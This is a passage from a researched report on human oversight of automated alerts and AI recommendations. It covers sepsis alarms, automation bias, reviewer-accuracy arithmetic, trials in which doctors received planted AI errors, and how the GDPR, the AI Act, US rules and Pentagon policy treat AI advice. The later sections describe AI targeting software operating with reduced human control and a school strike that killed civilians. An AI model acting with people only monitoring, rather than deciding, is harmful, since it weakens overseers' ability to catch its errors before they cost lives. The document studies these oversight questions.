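The second Epic model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and 30% of sepsis patients at the University of Michigan had already met the criteria for sepsis by then. Wong and colleagues excluded those patients when they set the sensitivity at 60%. If they are included, only about 42% of Michigan's sepsis patients could have had a reliable warning before onset.

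When a condition is rare, statistics can make the absence of an alert look more reassuring than it is. In the same study, 97% to 99% of patients without an alert were free of sepsis, but sepsis was so uncommon that a system that never gave an alert would have been right about 94% to 98% of all patients.

The danger grows when people stop checking for themselves. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that flagged conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed, considerably fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they handled traffic manually. Psychologists call this an omission error and class it, along with uncritical acceptance of advice, as automation bias. At the pumping station, a gauge on the wall protects the bearing only if somebody still reads it. Designers can help by showing the time of the last good reading, and by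 displaying "no score yet" instead of a blank space, which would suggest that nothing is wrong.

### Oversight for alarms

An organisation needs to measure false alarms and misses on its own site, and again after any big change in patients, pumps or software. It also needs a limit on alarm load and a rule for what to do when alarms exceed it. It can raise the alert threshold, with a known increase in missed cases, or move less urgent alerts to a list. Over a whole hospital stay, Wong and colleagues' model needed only 4 to 8 alerts per sepsis case, which they consider more useful for a watchlist than for interrupting someone. Because nobody sees the alerts that a raised threshold suppresses, a second person should approve the change and the log should record it.

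Each alarm also needs a named recipient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that oversight "does not arise incidentally"; organisations have to assign people to it and train them. An alert sent to everyone on a ward can easily leave nobody responsible for it. The SCREEN trial sent its alerts to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and required the bedside nurse and a physician to acknowledge them, according to its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. If nobody answers an alarm within a set time, the system should pass it to another person. Because an acknowledgement proves only that somebody pressed a button, managers should also check what staff did about the alarms they answered.

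Misses are the hardest thing to measure because no alarm points to them. Random sampling rarely finds them. In the pump example, one missed fault lies among about 9,900 silent checks, so a sample of 100 has roughly a 1% chance of including it. It is far more efficient to start from every wrecked bearing or confirmed sepsis case and look back for the warning that should have come. In hospitals, this method still overlooks some patients, because the records usually count sepsis only if somebody recognised and treated it. To find the patients whom both the software and the staff missed, a clinician has to read the charts of people who died or deteriorated without explanation and without an alert.

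## Recommending a course of action

A recommendation, unlike an alarm, proposes a response, such as moving the load from pump 2 to pump 1, which the operator can accept or reject. People usually justify this arrangement by saying that the operator will catch the system's mistakes. The benefit depends on how often the operator spots bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Whether the operator is legally the decision-maker is a separate question.

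### How advice works on a person

Suppose the software has scored four responses to the hot bearing: switch to pump 1, slow pump 2, send a technician, or carry on. The screen could list all four, with the highest score first. Ranking saves time, but an operator in a hurry may read only the first line and miss the other options. The screen could instead preselect "switch to pump 1", so that the operator can accept it by pressing Enter but must open a menu and type a reason to choose another option. Rejecting the advice then takes more work than following it, even if the advice is bad.

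The software might also display how confident it is in its advice, such as "93% confident". If the figure is calibrated, meaning that advice labelled 93% is right about 93% of the time, the operator can save careful checking for advice with lower figures, such as 60%. An explanation, such as a temperature chart or a page from the pump's manual, gives the operator something to check, but it also makes the advice more persuasive, even when it is wrong.

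Timing may matter too, because an operator who sees the proposal first may just look for reasons to agree with it, while one who has already written down "slow pump 2" has something to compare it with. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, proposes a scale from doctors who form their own hypotheses before consulting the system to doctors whose thinking starts from its output. Nobody has measured where doctors fall on this scale.

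### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, even when other available evidence contradicts it. When a system makes recommendations, this typically leads to errors of commission, in which the operator does the wrong thing because the system recommended it. In an older aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so. The same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the engine to idle, so operators' own accounts are a poor guide to whether they would follow bad advice.

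AI systems differ a good deal from the cockpit aids of the 1990s, but *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) argues that their effects on users have much the same structure, so the research on those aids still applies.

Operators can also make the opposite error to automation bias and wrongly reject good advice. The same person can make both errors in one shift. An operator may reject advice because they recently saw the system fail, or because they prefer the answer they had already given. This error gets less attention than automation bias, perhaps because it looks like independent judgement.

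### When a reviewer improves on the system

Simple arithmetic shows how the two errors combine. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the system's advice is correct, *w* the rate at which the operator overturns correct advice, and *d* the rate at which the operator corrects wrong advice. Then

accuracy of the pair = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

The first term is the correct advice that the operator leaves unchanged, and the second is the wrong advice that the operator corrects. Suppose *a* = 0.90, *w* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.30. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 900 are correct, and the operator wrongly overrides 45 of them. The other 100 are wrong, and the operator corrects 30. Together, the system and operator get 885 right, or 0.885, fewer than the 900 the system would have got right alone.

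Review raises accuracy only if the operator fixes more mistakes than they introduce. If *a* is the system's accuracy without review, *d* is the share of its mistakes that the operator fixes, and *w* is the share of its correct answers that the operator makes wrong, then review helps only when (1 − *a*)*d* > *aw*, or equivalently when *d*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

| System's accuracy | How many times larger *d* must be than *w* | Share of wrong advice to correct if *w* is 5% |
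|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | more than 12% |
| 80% | 4 | more than 20% |
| 90% | 9 | more than 45% |
| 95% | 19 | more than 95% |
| 99% | 99 | impossible |

As the system improves, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more chances to overturn correct advice. If the system is right 99% of the time, even a reviewer who catches every error will lower accuracy if they overturn more than about 1% of the correct advice.

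An operator who accepts everything has *w* = 0 and *d* = 0, so the pair scores exactly *a*. Automation bias alone therefore can't make the pair score lower than the system; only rejecting good advice can. But automation bias removes the safeguard the operator was there to provide, and if the system is worse than the operator, it also lowers the operator's performance to the system's level.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they rarely are. In the example, the operator corrects 30 wrong answers but makes 45 right ones wrong, so review is still worthwhile if the mistakes it fixes would have done, on average, more than 1.5 times as much harm as the ones it introduces. An operator who rejects only advice that could empty the town's tank might lower accuracy and still be well worth having.

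Accuracy also depends on which cases the operator reviews. Suppose the same system is right 98% of the time on the easy 80% of cases and 58% of the time on the rest, which still averages 90%. With the same *w* and *d* as before, overall accuracy rises to 91.9% if the operator reviews only the hard cases and falls to 88.5% if the operator reviews every case. But when the operator reviews only the hard cases, nobody checks the easy ones, so if the software carries out its own advice on those, it acts directly.

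### People, AI and the two together

Experiments on many tasks have found roughly what the formula predicts. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the combination, and in over 95% of the combinations a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

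The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. By the formula, the people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the advice. This is plausible, but their analysis did not test it.

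Most of those systems predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a review that AI agents run and update as new experiments appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and only 171 of the results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different subtasks, but this is a correlation, and those experiments may differ from the others in other ways.

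### Doctors given right and wrong advice

Medicine has the most detailed evidence, because researchers can give doctors written cases with known answers. The starting point was a disappointing trial, which Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to Sánchez, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it benefited little from its higher accuracy.

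Doctors have done better in later trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which some doctors got the AI's opinion first and others got it as a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

These trials measure the benefit of advice that is mostly right, but researchers have also planted errors in advice to measure the harm they cause. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half saw the recommendations unaltered, and the other half saw recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases. Diagnostic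 reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

If the doctors given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases where their advice was correct, they still got about 62% of the cases with deliberate errors right. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the flawed-advice group may never have seen the errors. Because the trial had no group without AI, it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

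*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped a great deal and incorrect advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level. Experience gives only partial protection against incorrect advice. In an older mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%.

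The trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found far less harm. Accuracy got worse after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, and pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer in only 0.2%. But these are percentages of all observations, including the many in which the AI's advice was right. If wrong advice was rare, pathologists may still have followed much of it.

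The formula requires both error rates from the same people, and *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides them. In the study, 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw the answers of an AI system called CORA, with passages from its sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

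The study's counts give *a* = 0.875, *w* = 0.104 and *d* = 0.337, so the doctors improved a lot but still ended up about five percentage points below CORA. To beat it at that rate of correction, they would have had to reject less than 5% of its good advice, but they rejected 10%. CORA was right 644 times, and the doctors' final answer was wrong in 67 of those cases. In 61 of the 67, they had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one. Undue rejection was therefore the main reason the pair did not outperform the system, although the paper's title is a warning about false reliance.

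That warning also has a basis. On 17 of the 48 occasions when the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor switched to a wrong answer. These were exam-style questions with no patient waiting. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence on diagnostic language models has the same limitation, because it comes from written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations.

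### Dividing the work in breast screening

The MASAI trial tested AI in routine care in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial included 105,934 women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that, in the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

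Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% less reading. But the extra cancers could have been harmless, and dangerous ones could have been missed. The final results therefore covered interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's test that AI support be no more than 20% worse, but it doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

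Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so AI helped detect more cancers without causing more false alarms. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble) or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is good evidence for a particular division of labour, but much weaker evidence that people are good at reviewing AI advice. It had no group in which the AI read alone, so its results can't establish whether the radiologists improved on the software. Part of the system's effect was also direct in the sense used here. If the system uses the risk score to assign a mammogram to a single reader and no person reviews that choice, no radiologist has the chance to insist on a second reading. In November 2026 England launched a larger trial of AI in breast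 screening, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Advice to expert forecasters

Hurricane forecasters have used competing computer models for guidance for decades, and the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the blends of models that its specialists consult, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Before Hurricane Isaias struck in October 2026, conventional models first predicted landfall in south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin,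 according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

Meteorologists can't check the model's reasoning because it has no physical equations to inspect. KJZZ quotes Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, as saying that this makes them "a little uncomfortable". The center's specialists can still check its forecast against other models' forecasts and its own past record. They also learn within days which forecast was right, and few doctors get feedback so quickly or so clearly. The center's operations chief told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists have to judge which to believe and how to blend them.

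The better the best model gets, the harder it is for that judgement to improve on it. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) describes an analysis by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, in which the DeepMind model beat all other computer guidance over the 2025 season, though its performance varied from storm to storm. Franklin still urged caution and said the model was in some ways harder to use than the leading traditional models. His analysis compared models with one another, so it doesn't show whether the specialists' own forecasts were better or worse than the DeepMind model alone. Consistency from one forecast to the next also matters, as well as average error. If the predicted landfall jumps 200 miles twice in a day, a town may stop listening, so a forecaster who smooths out the jumps may be right to accept some loss of accuracy.

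### Remedies and the evidence for them

One common proposal is that people should judge the case before they see the advice. The 2026 trial in *AI Consilium* gives little reason to expect a large gain in accuracy from this, since doctors did better than with conventional resources whether the AI's opinion came first or second. In Chanda and colleagues' study everyone answered first, and many still dropped correct answers. But a recorded first answer lets an organisation see whether people are changing right answers to wrong ones, which it can't see if they only click "accept". Answering first also keeps people in practice, and reviewers who lose skill will correct fewer of the system's mistakes. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine, though other changes over the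 same period could explain some of that drop.

Showing people the basis for the advice has had mixed results. Explanations and stated confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but in their 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not fix this.

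Chanda and colleagues' results suggest why. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a cited passage supported it, and 34% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer 92% of the time if they saw no support for CORA's, but only 35% if they thought a passage supported it. The last figure comes from 23 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. But a passage about the right disease can look like proof of a wrong answer, so a link to a source is a poor safeguard unless the reader checks that the source settles the question.

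Explanations may need feedback to be useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. Explanations were associated with better results than the person or the AI achieved alone when people also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse results when they didn't. This comparison is between different experiments, so it suggests that feedback matters but doesn't establish it. At a pumping station, feedback would mean telling operators the next day what the technician found inside the bearing.

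Warnings about specific pieces of advice have direct experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a score that averaged the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings gave doctors a second opinion as well as what the researchers call a nudge, so the trial can't separate the effect of closer attention from that of better information.

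Planted errors could also serve as a routine test. At the pumping station, the software might occasionally recommend switching to pump 1 while that pump is dismantled in the workshop, with a block to stop the command if the operator accepts it. The two trials used planted errors to measure reliance, but neither tested whether planting them in live work makes people more careful. Measuring an operator's catch rate precisely would also take many planted errors. An operator who catches 6 of 20 might have a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%, and catching 30 of 100 only narrows that range to between 22% and 40%.

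Organisations can more easily track overrides, the cases in which an operator rejects the advice, but they can learn very little from the rate alone. In the earlier example, the operator overrode 75 of 1,000 recommendations, 45 wrongly and 30 rightly, and the pair scored 88.5%. If a colleague also overrides 75, but 9 wrongly and 66 rightly, the pair scores 95.7%. To distinguish the two operators, somebody has to establish who was right in each case, and the override often destroys the evidence. If the operator stops pump 2 against advice to keep it running, nobody learns for certain whether it would have failed, although inspecting the bearing is the nearest substitute.

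### Designing advice around the operator

Another approach is to adapt the advice to the people receiving it instead of trying to change how they respond. Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos (2024), in *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, simulated a machine that wears out and a lazy operator who can keep producing, inspect the machine, or make a minor or major repair. The operator never makes minor repairs, and after a major one loses motivation for a step and almost always keeps producing.

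The researchers computed the best plan for a system with no human in it. This plan earned a reward of 26.49 over 20 steps when it was carried out automatically, but only 0.73 when it was given as advice to the lazy operator, who ignored much of it. Advice that took the operator's habits into account earned 14.47. Under a different reward function that discouraged recommending repairs, the two kinds of advice did equally well. The benefit of accounting for the operator's habits therefore depends on whether the best plan includes things the operator won't do.

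The simulation also assumes that the operator never knows anything the AI doesn't, although such knowledge is the main reason for having an operator. Another problem is that when a system chooses advice because people will follow it, the advice is no longer its estimate of what is best. If nobody at the station will drive out at night to grease a bearing, it may be better for the software to recommend switching pumps from the desk. But it should also show the operator that greasing the bearing was the first choice. Otherwise the manager won't find out that the night shift needs another technician.

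## When a recommendation amounts to a decision

Courts and regulators use different tests to determine whether an employee who formally approves a computer's proposal actually made the decision. For example, a clerk might handle loan applications with software that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and proposes refusing those who score below 40. The clerk may override the software, and does so in 3% of cases. Whether the law treats the score as only advice depends largely on the jurisdiction where the clerk works.

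### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on people or affect them about as seriously. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. Read literally, Article 22 doesn't cover the clerk's refusals, because a person makes each one.

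The Court of Justice of the European Union took a broader view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender had rejected an applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the credit score and got only a general outline.

According to TLT's *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. A bank employee's refusal of a loan could fall outside the article because it may not be fully automated. The court therefore considered the earlier step, in which SCHUFA's software automatically produces a score. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

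If the score didn't count as a decision, SCHUFA could say it had only prepared one, the bank could say its employee had made it, and the applicant could hold neither to the rules on automated decisions. The court called this a "lacuna in legal protection", in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, so applicants don't have to invoke it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out. The ban doesn't apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

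The court gave no figure for "strongly", and Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* treats its meaning as an open question. The court did note that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". That rate can differ from how often a clerk follows the score overall. Suppose a clerk follows the score for 97 of 100 applicants, 10 of whom have low scores. If the three exceptions are all loans to people with low scores, the clerk refuses only 7 of those 10. If the exceptions are all refusals of people with good scores, the clerk refuses all 10.

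The ruling also concerned a score from an outside agency. When a bank does its own scoring, there is no second company to pass responsibility to, so the issue is whether the clerk is really involved in the decision. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. Three overrides in a hundred could reflect careful review of a good score or hardly any review.

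In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, but its draft kept the phrase "based solely on automated processing".

### The AI Act's exemption

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that it presumes to be high-risk, and assessing people's creditworthiness is one of them. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) reproduces the four conditions, any one of which can be enough:

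- The system does a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or sway a completed human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that checks whether an application includes three payslips would probably qualify. A program that reviews the clerk's finished decisions every month and flags odd ones for a manager might also qualify.

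The credit score wouldn't qualify for the exemption because it profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them by automated processing of their personal data, and Article 6(3) denies the exemption to any listed system that does this. The score would therefore be high-risk whether the clerk followed it 97 times in 100 or 50.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (May 2026) treat a system's intended purpose as important to its classification. The law firm Freshfields reads them to mean that human involvement can't by itself keep a system out of the high-risk class, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Human involvement may still help a supplier argue that the system's role is only preparatory. Article 14 requires human oversight of systems that are classed as high-risk.

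Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) adds that a supplier relying on the exemption must document its assessment and make an entry in a public database. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, so suppliers are classifying systems in advance.

### Principal basis and material influence

If the clerk works for a US federal agency that lends to farmers, the relevant text is M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget dated 3 April 2025 (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). According to National Law Review, the memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must then manage the risks, for instance by testing the system before use and monitoring it afterwards. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal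 continuity in federal AI policy* reports that this category replaced two from the Biden administration, one for AI that affected rights and one for AI that affected safety.

The phrase is "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. A clerk's signature doesn't change the basis of the decision. An agency could argue that its clerk studies every file and reaches the same conclusion as the score independently, but if the two agree in 97 cases out of 100, the agency would need good evidence.

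M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. In June 2026, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered a separate policy for those systems, to be as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in "consequential decisions" about matters such as loans, jobs, housing and medical care (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). In May 2026, weeks before that law was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law covers tools that "materially influence" such decisions. It requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights.

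Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* states that the state's attorney general must adopt disclosure rules by the same day. A Colorado lender preparing for the law in December 2026 may therefore not yet have the final rules.

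A separate National Law Review article explains that a tool has material influence when it plays a meaningful role in the decision. That looks like a lower standard than "a principal basis". Suppose a lender weighs income, debts, the score and four other factors, and the score changes the outcome in 10 of 100 cases. The score plays a meaningful role, although it isn't the main reason for most outcomes. If it changed the outcome in 97 of 100 cases, it would very probably meet both standards.

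### Whether a doctor can check the advice

The medical equivalent of the clerk is a doctor who follows a program's treatment advice for 97 patients in 100. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software is meant to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't "rely primarily" on them. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the full text. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA sorts this software into "device" and "non-device" products and regulates only the former.

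The figure of 97 does not directly affect whether a program is regulated. A program that shows which patient data it used, explains its method and cites the studies behind it can escape regulation if it meets the other conditions, even if the doctor nearly always agrees with it. A program that gives an answer with no way to see where it came from is probably a device, even if the doctor rejects half its advice.

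The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Previously, exempt software had to offer a list of options. Hooper Lundy says the agency will no longer enforce its rules against a program that makes a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the program meets the other conditions. Time pressure still counts against a program. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that, in the FDA's view, a professional may be unable to review the basis of advice meant for time-critical decisions. The FDA hasn't said which decisions those are, but the principle is sound, because a doctor with two minutes to decide has little time to check references.

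Of these tests, the FDA's most closely matches the distinction between indirect and direct action, which depends on whether somebody could knowingly refuse. But the trials with planted errors suggest that a doctor who can check the advice may still not do so.

### Why the answers differ

| Rule | Operative words | Result for a score followed in 97 of 100 cases | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
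| GDPR Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing"; "draws strongly" | Probably a decision, if an outside agency supplies the score and a low one nearly always means refusal | In force |
| AI Act Article 6(3) | "not materially influencing" | High-risk, because the score profiles people; the 97 is irrelevant | High-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| M-25-21 | "a principal basis" | Very probably high-impact | In force for federal agencies |
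| Colorado SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | Very probably covered | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FDA exemption | "independently review the basis" | Depends on whether the doctor can check the advice; the 97 is irrelevant | In force, with guidance revised in January 2026 |

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. A supplier has to classify a product under the AI Act or the FDA's rules before anybody has used it, so those tests are based on the product's purpose and design, not on how often people follow its recommendations. Article 22 protects somebody whom a lender may already have refused, so the court could consider how lenders use a score.

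The two laws also have different consequences. A lender can use a score that falls under Article 22 only if one of the exceptions applies. The Colorado law mostly requires lenders to make disclosures and give applicants certain rights, so it makes sense that it covers weaker forms of influence.

Companies can also evade each test in a different way. A lender worried about the "almost all cases" test could tell clerks to approve a few applicants with low scores at random, without improving any decisions. A supplier could describe a ranking tool as preparatory, or attach twenty references that doctors won't open.

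A high rate of agreement doesn't even prove that the score has much influence. If the clerk agrees with the software in 97 cases out of 100 but would have agreed in only 80 without seeing the score, the score changed at least 17 decisions. If the clerk would have agreed in 97 anyway, it may have changed none. A lender can estimate the score's influence by having clerks decide a sample of cases before they see it. The results would be better evidence of "material influence" than the override rate, though they wouldn't show whether the clerk had the time and information to reject the software's answer.

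### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The same problem arises in war, where software can propose a target and an officer can approve it. The AI Act excludes military uses. The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023.

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, like a homing missile fired at a particular ship. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that these definitions are based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.

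Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both need realistic testing, trained operators and legal review. Most autonomous weapons, but not semi-autonomous ones, also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding.

The directive does not require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an army colonel who said in 2021 that policy required a person to authorise each engagement, and calls that claim wrong. The "appropriate" human judgement that the directive calls for can mean approving each shot or deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets.

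As currently worded, the directive probably doesn't cover stand-alone software that only nominates targets. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons mentions identifying potential targets, drawing an operator's attention to them and ranking them, but only as functions of a weapon system. A program that sends a ranked list to a planner's screen doesn't fire anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the US should treat the software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, and says this would require a new definition.

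Even if it did, the tool would count as semi-autonomous as long as an operator formally selected each target, so it would not need senior approval. The operator's selection would have the same effect as the clerk's signature on a literal reading of Article 22, and the directive has no equivalent of the SCHUFA ruling for cases where the selection is only a formality. The directive also does not cover cyber capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

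NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive and ordered a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July for tighter definitions rather than a new framework, partly because people routinely confuse the existing categories.

The Pentagon's separate guidance on choosing targets has been moving towards less human involvement. A version approved in April 2026, which Bloomberg obtained, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That would put people on the loop instead of in it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true if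 the guidance describes future systems and the official was describing current ones.

### Maven and the Minab school

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. US planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the system helped identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons for them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with its help, the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

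On the first day, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The number of children killed is 123 in other reports, and Klare puts the total dead at more than 170. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Walls and separate entrances had since divided it from the base, and satellite images showed a playground.

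US officials have told reporters that American forces carried out the strike. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to hold the United States directly responsible, but the US has denied responsibility.

Officials familiar with an unpublished Pentagon investigation gave the account of how the school became a target. Much of the published detail comes from a single Bloomberg report, so the many articles that repeat it do not independently confirm it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* describes the sequence of events.

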